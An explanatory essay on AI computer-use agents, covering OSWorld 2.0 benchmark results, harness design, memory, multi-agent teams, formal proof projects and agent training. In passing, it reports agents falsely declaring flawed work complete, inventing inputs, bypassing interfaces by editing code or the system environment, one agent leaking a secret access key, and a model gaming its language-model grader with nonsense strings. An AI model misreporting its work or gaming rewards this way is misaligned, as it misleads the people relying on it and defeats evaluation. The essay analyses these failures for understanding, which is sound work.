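If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, a model that completed 24% of half-hour tasks would complete only about 4% of 67-minute tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 19% of the tasks in that range, but its success rate dropped sharply on tasks longer than 137 minutes. Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 also completed none of the tasks in the last row, though the comparison left out Opus 4.8. That row has only 17 tasks, so a model that could complete 5% of such work would still have about a 42% chance of completing none. The drop on long tasks looks real, but the zero doesn't show that agents can't complete tasks that long.

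Agents also struggled with many short tasks. XLANG Lab classed a task as easy if agents' average partial score was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3. Among tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy and 44% were hard. Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model completes half the time, may therefore carry over only partly from programming to general computer use.

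### Information that is missing or changes

XLANG Lab concludes that agents could usually operate the software but lost track of information, especially when the request didn't include it or when it changed during the work.

In the purchase-order task, for example, the user is an accountant who has to approve or reject requests under rules a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera that the rules would have excluded. A later message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice each message, work out which earlier decisions it affects, and change those rows in the spreadsheet. Opus 4.7 missed one late approval. A person might miss it too, but someone who saw the notification would probably understand that the spreadsheet was now wrong. XLANG Lab found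 that agents tended to treat such messages as irrelevant.

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. In one of the visa tasks, a student's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme requires $18,000. One agent completed all nine questionnaires, stopped before signing and asked for a new certificate. When the simulated user supplied one, the agent noticed that it had the same account number and dates as the old one and asked about that too. Weaker agents submitted the application without the missing evidence. So the better models could ask good questions in June, but they didn't always recognise when they needed to.

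A task's score alone doesn't identify why an agent failed. An agent can fail a task with changing messages because it can't edit a spreadsheet, for example. XLANG Lab therefore examined individual attempts by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 to find out whether a particular difficulty had caused the failure. This method is sensible, but it depends on judgement. Hidden and changing information clearly causes failures, but the evidence that it causes more of them than anything else is weaker than XLANG Lab's summary suggests, because the raw scores don't clearly show the same pattern. Opus 4.7 averaged 50.4% partial completion on tasks with unstated information, slightly above its overall average, but only 43.9% on tasks that required visual precision. Both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fully completed 30% of the ten tasks with changing conditions, more than twice their overall rates.

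The agents also had some trouble reading or locating things on the screen, Opus 4.7 in 46% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 in 20%. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement kept moving, so its "Close" button was no longer in the same place when an agent clicked. Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement, and GPT-5.5 received full marks by working through the site's code instead, the detour that Steelman Labs cites.

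### Stopping too early and repairing too little

The agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The agents spent more of their activity, about 10%, on checking results, which XLANG Lab counted separately. The lab expects unusually large gains from more monitoring and self-repair.

The 7% figure is weak evidence for that by itself, because an agent can spend little effort on repair simply because it makes few errors. The agent from the start of this section, which gets 99% of its steps right and repairs 90% of its errors, makes about three errors in 300 steps. If each repair takes five steps, it spends only about 4% of its effort on repair and still succeeds 74% of the time.

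GPT-5.5 stopped early or wrongly declared the task complete in 83% of its attempts, and Opus 4.7 did so in 80%. GPT-5.5 usually had plenty of steps and time left when it stopped. It ran out of either on only one of the 108 tasks, and raising its limit from 150 steps to 500 made almost no difference to its score. GPT-5.5 itself labeled the attempts from reports on each one, and people then checked the labels, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

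More repair wouldn't be enough if the agent kept trying the same thing. In 91% of Opus 4.7's attempts and 95% of MiniMax M3's, the agent repeatedly retried, reset or changed strategy without learning enough to make progress. To make a useful repair, the agent first needs to know what went wrong, and it may not.

An agent can also check its work carefully but check the wrong thing. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a site for storing code. It saw a secret access key in one of the files but continued working, uploaded that file with the others, and later opened the site to confirm that the files were there. A separate safety check recorded the leak, but the attempt still received full marks for the task because even binary completion covers only what the checkpoints test.

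Scoring problems may make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. About 40% of the attempts by each of the two leading models were labeled as having a possible mismatch between the intended result and the state that the scoring system recorded. This category includes expired sessions and environments that reset themselves. The label doesn't mean that the score was wrong, but some failures probably weren't entirely the agent's fault.

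### Writing code or using the screen

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reached similar partial scores in different ways. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its activity on code, files and direct requests to programs. Opus 4.7 relied much more on the screen, spending roughly 37% of its activity on the visible interface and about the same share on code. GPT-5.5 used about 37,000 output tokens per task, compared with about 150,000 for Opus 4.7.

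Their mistakes differed accordingly. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's data directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed the late approval. In a presentation task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial on an animated effect and created a series of finished images, although the task required objects the user could still edit. Opus 4.7 spent a long time working in the application and ended with picture objects that only approximated the effect.

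An agent that works in code risks missing a rule that appears only in the visible application, or failing to produce the kind of editable file the user needs. Working through the screen avoids some of that risk, but every extra step is another chance to lose a detail. Some tasks suit either approach.

Although Opus 4.7 used the screen more than GPT-5.5, it bypassed the visible interface on 45 tasks, mostly by changing the system environment, while GPT-5.5 did so on 27. XLANG Lab studied one run per model, and the models differ in much more than style, so the comparison can't establish which style is better.

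### Scores since June

OSWorld 2.0 scores rose quickly over the summer, and some reports confused partial scores with full completion rates. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had a partial score of 73% and, according to Steel.dev, completed 28.25% of the tasks in full. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) called the 73% a "success rate" and took it to mean that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without a person. The 62.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol is also a partial score. Public trackers add to the confusion because Epoch AI charts binary completion while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial completion.

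The table gives the main results on Steel.dev's list in late November 2026.

| Agent | Partial completion | Binary completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on the offline tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, on the offline tasks |
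| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |

Sai is almost five points ahead of Opus 5 on partial completion but three points behind on binary completion. A company that wants an agent to prepare drafts for its staff might therefore prefer Sai, while one that wants finished work might prefer Opus 5.

Small differences in the table mean little. XLANG Lab released a new version of the benchmark in August with changed tasks and grading, and OpenAI and Google used only the tasks that work offline. Simular and Snorkel AI, a data company, helped create the benchmark. Still, Opus 5's partial score varied by only 2.3 percentage points between testers: Anthropic reported 70.6%, OpenAI's launch table gave 70.2% on the offline tasks, and Snorkel AI measured 68.3%. Differences of this size are too small to explain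 the gains since June.

### Which of the June findings still hold

Agents still leave most long tasks unfinished, but by a much smaller margin. The best binary score rose from 20.6% to 32.0%, excluding Fable 5.1, which took a modified test. With Fable 5.1 included, the best score doubled.

Agents also still struggle to get everything right. Opus 4.8's average score on the tasks it didn't finish works out to about 43%, since (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 0.43. The same calculation gives about 62% for both Fable 5.1 and Sai. Newer agents get further into the tasks they fail, and many of their failures are probably like the expense claim, with most of the work done and a few details wrong.

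A later result weakens XLANG Lab's June conclusion that each extra point of binary completion requires disproportionately more tokens. XLANG Lab put the cost of Opus 4.8 at about $72 per task, while Simular reports $15.70 per task for Sai, which completes more tasks. The cost per completed task is about $56 for Sai and about $350 for Opus 4.8.

It is harder to say whether agents can now finish the longest tasks. Only 17 of the 108 tasks take 163 minutes or more, so an agent could reach Fable 5.1's 41.7% without completing any of them. Answering the question would require new results broken down by task length.

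There are some signs of progress on checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, lists computer use among the areas with the largest gains. In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished. XLANG Lab described similar faults in June, but in a different setting. The agents in the December office study still reported most of their flawed work as done, even on tasks much shorter than these.

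## The software around the model: memory, tools and teams of agents

The agent that filled in the expense claim needed rules it had read almost 300 steps earlier. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It works only from the text and images that the harness sends each time, so the harness determined whether the agent still had those rules.

### What the harness does on each turn

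At turn 5 of the dentist example, the harness assembles the model's input: standing instructions (such as "ask before paying for anything"), the person's request, a description of each tool, and as much of the history as it keeps. The model replies with a tool call to reload the list of free times. The harness checks that the call is valid and permitted, runs it and collects the result. If the page is very long, the harness may keep only the part with the times. It then adds the result to the history, checks its limits and starts the next turn.

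Small choices in the harness can decide whether the agent succeeds. If the harness cuts off the 16:15 slot when trimming the page, the model will conclude that the only free slot is 13:00, which clashes with the person's meeting.

The choice of tools matters too, because each tool's description takes up space and adds an option for the model to consider. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says that agents with 20 or more tools often struggle to pick the right one. One remedy is a search tool that lets the model load other tools' descriptions only when it needs them. Anthropic says this can cut token use by up to 85%.

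Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* by giving ten models the same searching, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, once with only the relevant tools and once with all the tools together. GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 48.4 to 45.0. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Sonnet 4.5 improved from 16.2 to 23.1 with all the tools. Some agents made good use of tools meant for other tasks, for example by looking up an AI model in an online library of models instead of searching the web for it. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may handle a long list of tools better.

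### Why the context window fills up

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the model's history, with 1,500 for the screenshot and 500 for the model's reasoning, its action and any other text. (The real numbers depend on the model and image size.) A context window of 200,000 tokens would be full after 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0, which would produce a history of 636,000 tokens.

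A window of a million tokens would hold everything, but the harness sends the history again on every turn. Over the whole task, the model would take in

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 318) ≈ 101 million tokens

At $8 per million input tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that comes to about $811. Real bills are much lower because providers charge less for text the model has recently processed. But the total still grows with the square of the number of steps.

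The simplest remedy is to delete old screenshots. If the harness keeps all the text but only the last ten images, the history is 174,000 tokens long by the end, and the total falls to about 30 million. But the agent can no longer see the deleted screenshots. In the expense claim, the image showing the user's employee number would be gone ten steps after the agent found it, and the agent would lose the number unless the model had written it down.

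A long history can also make the model's answers worse. Li and colleagues set several context limits and made agents keep working until they reached each one, even if they would have stopped earlier. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. Agents sometimes got a task right with a short history and wrong with a longer one. Part of this difference is chance, since each limit meant a new run, and forcing an agent to continue after it has finished is a harsh test. Still, the results suggest that a bigger context window won't solve the problem by itself.

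### What each kind of memory loses

When the context window is nearly full, many harnesses prompt the model to summarise the history and then continue from the summary, a process called compaction. This saves a lot of space, but the model has to guess which details it will need. A summary of the expense claim might include the fact that the agent had read the reimbursement rules but omit how the daily allowance depends on location. The model can also record a guess as a fact. If it writes "all receipts found" when it has only assumed so, the agent has little reason to look again.

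An agent can instead write notes to a file as it works. An account code copied into a file stays unchanged, however many summaries follow. But the agent has to recognise that the code matters when it sees it, and notes go out of date. In the purchase-order task, a note giving the hardware limit as $1,000 would have been wrong once the manager raised the limit to $2,000.

Retrieval avoids the need to choose in advance what to keep. The harness stores the full record outside the context window, and the agent searches it when necessary. But the agent may not search if nothing in its context indicates that there is something to find. Even if it does, a search for "hardware limit" may return the old message and miss the new one.

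When a new agent takes over, or the same model restarts with an empty context, the harness can pass on a handover file that lists what is finished, what remains and where the project's files are. Handover files tend to leave out why decisions were made and which approaches failed, so the next agent may undo a deliberate choice or repeat a failed attempt.

A short, useful record can help an agent more than a complete history. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that noticed a dialog box had stopped responding in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. The observation stayed in the agent's history, yet it kept going back to the same dialog for more than 400 steps. With the paper's harness, a short record listed the failure and the evidence still missing. Later agents read the record and worked on the missing evidence, and the score rose from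 0.59 to 0.92.

### Separate planners and checkers

The harness that Ma and colleagues built at Alibaba divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps the record of requirements, files and facts, and marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It can't see or operate the computer. It gives one subtask at a time to an executor, which starts with an empty context and has up to 30 minutes. An auditor then has five minutes to inspect the result, but can't change anything. The manager marks a requirement as completed only if the auditor's evidence supports it, whatever the executor reported. The harness discards the executor's history before starting the next round, and runs at most 25 rounds.

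This design addresses agents' tendency to declare flawed work finished. In one task, the agent had to apply heading styles through the menus of LibreOffice, a free office suite. A single agent edited the file's code instead, saw that the headings looked right and stopped, so it scored zero. The three-role harness scored 0.89 on the same task. Its executor used the menus, and its auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file.

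How much a checker helps depends on which errors it catches. Let q be the chance that the executor gets a subtask right, c the chance that the checker rejects wrong work, and f the chance that it rejects correct work. If the executor redoes rejected work until it passes, the share of accepted work that is correct is

q(1 − f) / (q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − c))

Suppose an agent gets 80% of subtasks right (q = 0.8) and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct results (f = 0.05). If the checker catches 90% of errors, about 97% of the results it accepts are correct. The chance of getting ten subtasks all right then rises from 11% without the checker to 77% with it. If the checker catches only 30% of errors, that chance is just 18%.

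When the same model does the work and checks it, it may well make the same mistake twice, such as misreading a digit. Anthropic also warns of checkers that approve the whole job after one or two tests pass. It recommends telling them exactly which tests to run and including inputs that should fail.

Another approach is to make several attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds 40% of the time, four independent attempts include at least one success 87% of the time, since 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87. But the gain depends on recognising a successful attempt, and choosing at random brings the success rate back to 40%. Li and colleagues consistently found a gap between how often agents produced a correct attempt and how often they selected it. The method also needs an environment that the harness can copy or reset, so that repeated attempts don't have repeated real effects, such as booking four dentist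 appointments.

### What teams gain, and what they cost

Each helper in a team usually works in its own context window and returns only its results to the lead agent, which combines them. Even one helper can save space in the lead agent's context window. In Anthropic's example, a customer-support agent needs the status of an order, so a helper reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens the agent needs.

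Anthropic estimates that teams of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent work, because the agents repeat background information, exchange messages and summarise their results. Teams also often take longer, so their main benefit is broader coverage. Anthropic advises against dividing the work by job title. In one of its experiments, separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing software spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Giving one agent a whole feature, including its tests, is usually better because that agent already has the information it needs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compares five ways to organise a team and recommends starting with the simplest that could work.

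Searching for security flaws suits a team of agents because one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents, which ran on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but much of this advantage came from being free to search more of the code. About half of its discoveries lay outside the folders assigned to the independent agents, and within those folders the two methods did about equally well. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, which is a good reason to use both.

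Coordination is much harder when agents depend on each other's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents each build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the shared program fell steeply as teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents got most of their changes in while also working in each other's files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

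Part of the difficulty is that the number of pairs of agents that might need to communicate grows faster than the number of agents. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n agents, which is 45 pairs for 10 agents and 3,160 for 80. If the agents communicate only with a lead agent, there are just n − 1 links, but the lead's context window then has to hold everything that matters.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started a game at the same moment, 18 gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". And agents can fail to share what they know. In another experiment, groups of four had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models 17% to 36% of the time.

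### Two very long proofs

Teams of agents have produced their most impressive results so far in mathematics, where two projects translated famous proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Over 11 days in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic published it in September. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents produced 13 million lines of Lean and about 6 billion output tokens. The researcher Tianyi Peng directed them with occasional remarks such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", and people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

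Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had designed at Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the lab behind it, the platform organizes a project as a single tree of statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. Each statement is linked to the smaller ones it depends on, so an agent can look up which statements are ready to prove without remembering the project's history. The platform also keeps a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

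The agents checked one another's plans as well as their proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record, describes a lemma that one agent expected to take days. Another agent noticed that the lemma depended on a theorem expected to take months, and found a shortcut for the case they needed.

Axiom Math, an AI company, took on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry much as the periodic table lists the elements. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. People seem to have played a larger part than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 4 core contributors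 and 27 others in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and include the blueprint that the staff gave the agents at the start. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, and the most serious one forced the team to take a different route.

In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents and no specialised platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers, each on its own virtual machine. The agents shared files through Git, a standard system for tracking changes to code. They claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary database that could handle many agents writing at once.

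| | Fermat, August | Fermat, repeated | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directing the work | One researcher | None | Axiom staff (31 named contributors) |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |

The second Fermat team was about nine times as fast and used a third of the output tokens, roughly 2 billion, which would cost about $80,000 at the public price of Claude Fable 5.2. But the comparison is weak evidence of the value of extra agents, because the second team had a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier project.

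Some teams are even larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports a proof that took 10,000 OpenAI agents 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a century of continuous work by one agent.

### Why a proof checker makes work easy to divide

A statement in Lean is exact, so one agent can use a theorem in its own proof while another is still trying to prove it. Lean checks the finished proof mechanically, so nobody has to know how the other agent worked or whether it is reliable. In the August project, statements and proofs were in separate files, so agents rarely interfered with each other's work.

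Checking also stops errors from accumulating. The final Fermat proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of being correct and nobody checked them, the chance that all were correct would be about one in seven trillion. Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, and an agent tries again. Failed attempts do no harm outside the project, and finished pieces remain useful. Work from the unsuccessful early attempts made up about 7% of the final proof, not counting routine generated code.

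Lean can't check whether a statement expresses what its author meant. A false statement can waste days of work, so agents usually checked each one before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, recommends further tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched the standard one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

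Most office work has no such checker. A program can't confirm that an agent chose the right location for a daily allowance unless someone has already worked out the answer. The auditor in an office harness is therefore usually another language model, which makes errors of its own. The success of 1,000 agents on a proof therefore doesn't mean that 1,000 agents could run an accounts department.

### The same model in different harnesses

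Researchers can measure what a harness contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. Ma and colleagues reproduce official results from WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that need both the screen and typed commands. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and Codex CLI is OpenAI's, while OpenClaw and Hermes Agent ran models from both companies.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7, tasks passed | GPT-5.5, tasks passed |
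|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Codex CLI | 13.2% | 35.1% |

Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, and GPT-5.5 scored 20 points higher. Their best scores were only 6 points apart. Each model did best in its own developer's harness and worst in the rival's, so testing both models only in Claude Code or only in Codex CLI would have given a misleading ranking.

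Ma and colleagues then added their three-role harness to Claude Code and used the same model for every role.

| Test and model | Score before | Score after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line only), Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |
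| OSWorld 2.0 (34 tasks), Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Not given |

The 29-point gain on WeaveBench is the strongest evidence here, because both versions used the same model, underlying agent and permissions. The OSWorld 2.0 results are weaker evidence. Qwen went from completing 3 of 108 tasks to 9, and Opus from 7 of 34 to 12. The earlier scores also came from agents that took one action at a time, while the new harness could send each subtask to either a screen agent or a command-line agent, so some of the improvement may come from that difference.

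Extra tokens might also explain part of the gain, since a single agent with 2.3 times the budget could have tried again, but they can't explain all of it. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, the new harness raised Opus 4.7's average score from 0.68 to 0.81 while cutting its token use from 16.5 million to 11.1 million per task. Qwen's score rose from 0.52 to 0.73, above Opus's score in plain Claude Code, but its token use more than tripled, from 10.7 million to 34.3 million. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stronger model completes its subtasks in fewer rounds, while the weaker one spends many tokens on repeated attempts.

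Nearly all of Qwen's improvement on the games came from six tasks on which it had previously scored almost nothing. It did slightly worse than before on another six. The harness mostly helped with attempts that had gone completely wrong. It helped less where the difficulty lay in a single skill, such as reading an image or designing an algorithm. When an auditor rejects a bad algorithm, the model still has to come up with a better one.

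## How agents learn, in training and on the job

The skills that a harness can't supply have to come from the model. It learns nearly all of them before release, while its developer adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token it is likely to produce next. A model usually learns to act in two stages, first by copying recorded work, then by attempting tasks itself and learning from the results.

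### Copying recorded work

The recordings are trajectories in which a person or another agent completed a task. At each step, training raises the probability of the action in the recording. If π(a | h) is the probability that the model chooses action a after history h, imitation looks for the weights that make

log π(a₁ | h₁) + log π(a₂ | h₂) + … + log π(aₙ | hₙ)

as large as possible. This is ordinary next-token training, except that much of the text to predict consists of tool calls.

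By imitation, a model learns to write valid tool calls and find its way around common software, but it learns much less about recovering from errors. In most recordings of a dentist booking, the clinic's site would accept the first slot, so the model would see few examples of the error at turn 4. The model's own mistakes also take it to screens that no recording contains, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that, in the worst case, the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the number of steps.

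Recordings are also expensive to make, and each one shows a single route through the task. If the recording uses a menu, a keyboard shortcut that does the same job counts as an error. In *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey of agent training, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that copying alone can't take an agent beyond the knowledge of the people who made or checked the recordings.

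### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answer. The agent attempts a task, and a program checks the outcome and returns a reward R, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Any route to the right outcome counts. Training then changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η A [∇ log π(a₁ | h₁) + … + ∇ log π(aₙ | hₙ)]

Each term ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction to change the weights to make action a more likely. The small number η sets the size of the change. A, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt went than expected. The update makes the attempt's actions more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. This is the basic policy gradient. Practical systems also limit how much one update can change the model.

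The method needs some idea of what to expect. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a cheap solution in 2024, which is to run the same task several times and compare the attempts with one another:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose an agent tries to move the appointment eight times, in eight identical copies of the clinic's site, and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether or not the action affected the outcome.

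If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the mean and the agent learns nothing. An agent with a 1% chance of success would succeed at least once in only about 8% of such groups. At 50%, more than 99% of groups would contain both successes and failures. This is one reason to start with imitation, since a model that can't yet write a valid tool call would almost never earn a reward. For the same reason, developers want tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. Huang and colleagues describe systems that make tasks harder as the agent improves, including one in which a second model proposes tasks that the first is unsure how to solve.

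### Which of 300 actions to credit

If an agent misreads a reimbursement rule at step 9 of a 300-step expense claim and fails despite getting every other step right, the update makes all 300 actions less likely. A lucky success would likewise reinforce every pointless click. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared this kind of training to "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The result of each attempt provides little information. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and the result of an attempt with a 25% chance of success carries about 0.8 bits, which is less than 0.003 bits for each of 300 actions.

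Good actions turn up in successes more often than bad ones do, so the errors tend to cancel out, but only over many attempts. If one way of reading the rules leads to success 30% of the time and another 20% of the time, the agent would need about 300 attempts, half with each reading, before the gap reached two standard errors (√(0.37/150) ≈ 0.05, against a difference of 0.10). At 300 steps each, that is 90,000 actions to learn one lesson with reasonable confidence, although the agent also learns other lessons from the same attempts.

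Rewarding individual steps gives the agent more to learn from, but a person or program has to score them. Huang and colleagues report that step rewards help more in logical work such as coding than in creative writing, and that the models that assign them often score intermediate steps too highly. Agents also learn to produce whatever the scorer rates highly. Karpathy described a model whose reward for solving maths problems suddenly became almost perfect. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into strings like "dhdhdhdh". The language model judging the answers had never encountered such strings and happened to give them high scores.

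One partial remedy is to reward only the improvement from one step to the next, with a cap. If an agent repeats a step that scored 0.6, the improvement is zero, so it can't collect the reward again. For long office tasks, checkpoints like those in OSWorld 2.0 could also serve as partial rewards, but someone has to write them for every task.

### Making environments in bulk

An agent can't practise by making thousands of bookings at a real clinic. It needs environments that it can damage and that the developer can reset. Developers can write a working copy of a website in code, which makes the result easy to check. They can have a language model make up the response to each tool call, which takes little work but is less realistic. Or they can give the agent a saved copy of a real database to read and change, which Huang and colleagues present as a compromise.

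Most of these environments don't change while the agent thinks, so an agent trained only in them would have had no practice dealing with another patient taking a slot first.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) complain in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean different things. They distinguish between more attempts, more tasks and new rules. The dentist example shows why this distinction matters.

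| What the developer adds | Example | What the agent should get better at |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Thousands of tries at moving one appointment | That job on that site |
| More tasks | Cancelling a visit, or booking one for a child, on the same site | Other jobs on that site |
| New rules | A site that holds a slot for only five minutes, or one that accepts only typed commands | Working out how an unfamiliar site behaves |

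Zhang and colleagues define an environment by the same parts as the agent loop (states, actions, the rules T and observations), plus the feedback it returns. A new task changes only the goal, while a new environment changes at least one part of the environment in a way that an agent could detect. They measure the distance between two environments by finding the way of acting that makes the observations and feedback differ most. If no way of acting reveals a difference, the distance is zero, even if the environments' code differs.

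A new colour scheme changes what an agent sees in a screenshot, so this measure gives a distance above zero even though booking works exactly as before. Zhang and colleagues want "meaningfully different" rules, but deciding which differences are meaningful takes judgement. They class InfiniteWeb, which generates websites, as a source of more tasks, because its checks cover only the parts of each site that particular tasks need. They class EnvScaler, which builds environments with new tools, and AutoEnv, which varies the underlying rules, as sources of new environments.

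Because such environments run on code, developers can control them and check the results, but someone has to write or generate each one. A learned world model, a neural network that predicts what an environment would do next, can cover far more situations, but its predictions can be wrong. If it simulates a booking site that confirms appointments at closed clinics, an agent trained inside it might learn to exploit that error.

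### Whether skills transfer to unfamiliar software

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need to train under many sets of rules because their performance often collapses when the rules change. But their paper is a position paper, and there is less direct evidence of transfer than its title suggests. The best support that Huang and colleagues cite comes from AgentGym and AgentBank, two projects that trained agents on a mix of web, programming, tool-use and simulated physical tasks. This variety improved results in those domains and on tasks outside them. Huang and colleagues warn, however, that each extra environment tends to help less than the last.

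Existing models depend somewhat on familiar interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on OSWorld when Hu and colleagues gave it extra tools, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed three times as many WeaveBench tasks in Anthropic's harness as in OpenAI's. In both comparisons, the goals stayed the same while the available actions changed.

Near-perfect scores in Excel, Word and PowerPoint are weak evidence that agents can handle unfamiliar software, since those are among the programs that developers are most likely to use in training. OSWorld 2.0 provides better evidence because its 31 websites were new when the benchmark launched, and XLANG Lab found that agents could usually operate them. But a made-up bank's website still has a balance, a list of transactions and a search box in roughly the usual places, so an agent can rely on general knowledge of websites, much as a person does, without working out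 new rules.

### After release

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. An agent that has filled in 500 expense claims starts the next one with the same weights it had for the first. Anything it has learned about the company's habits has to be stored in its notes or somewhere else the harness can fetch it from. The developer may use records of past work to train a later model.

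David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want agents to learn much more from their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have already used most of the best human-written data, and that imitation can't produce discoveries that no person has made. They propose agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. These agents would act directly in the world, receive rewards based on the measurable consequences of their actions, and develop ways of reasoning that may differ from human thought.

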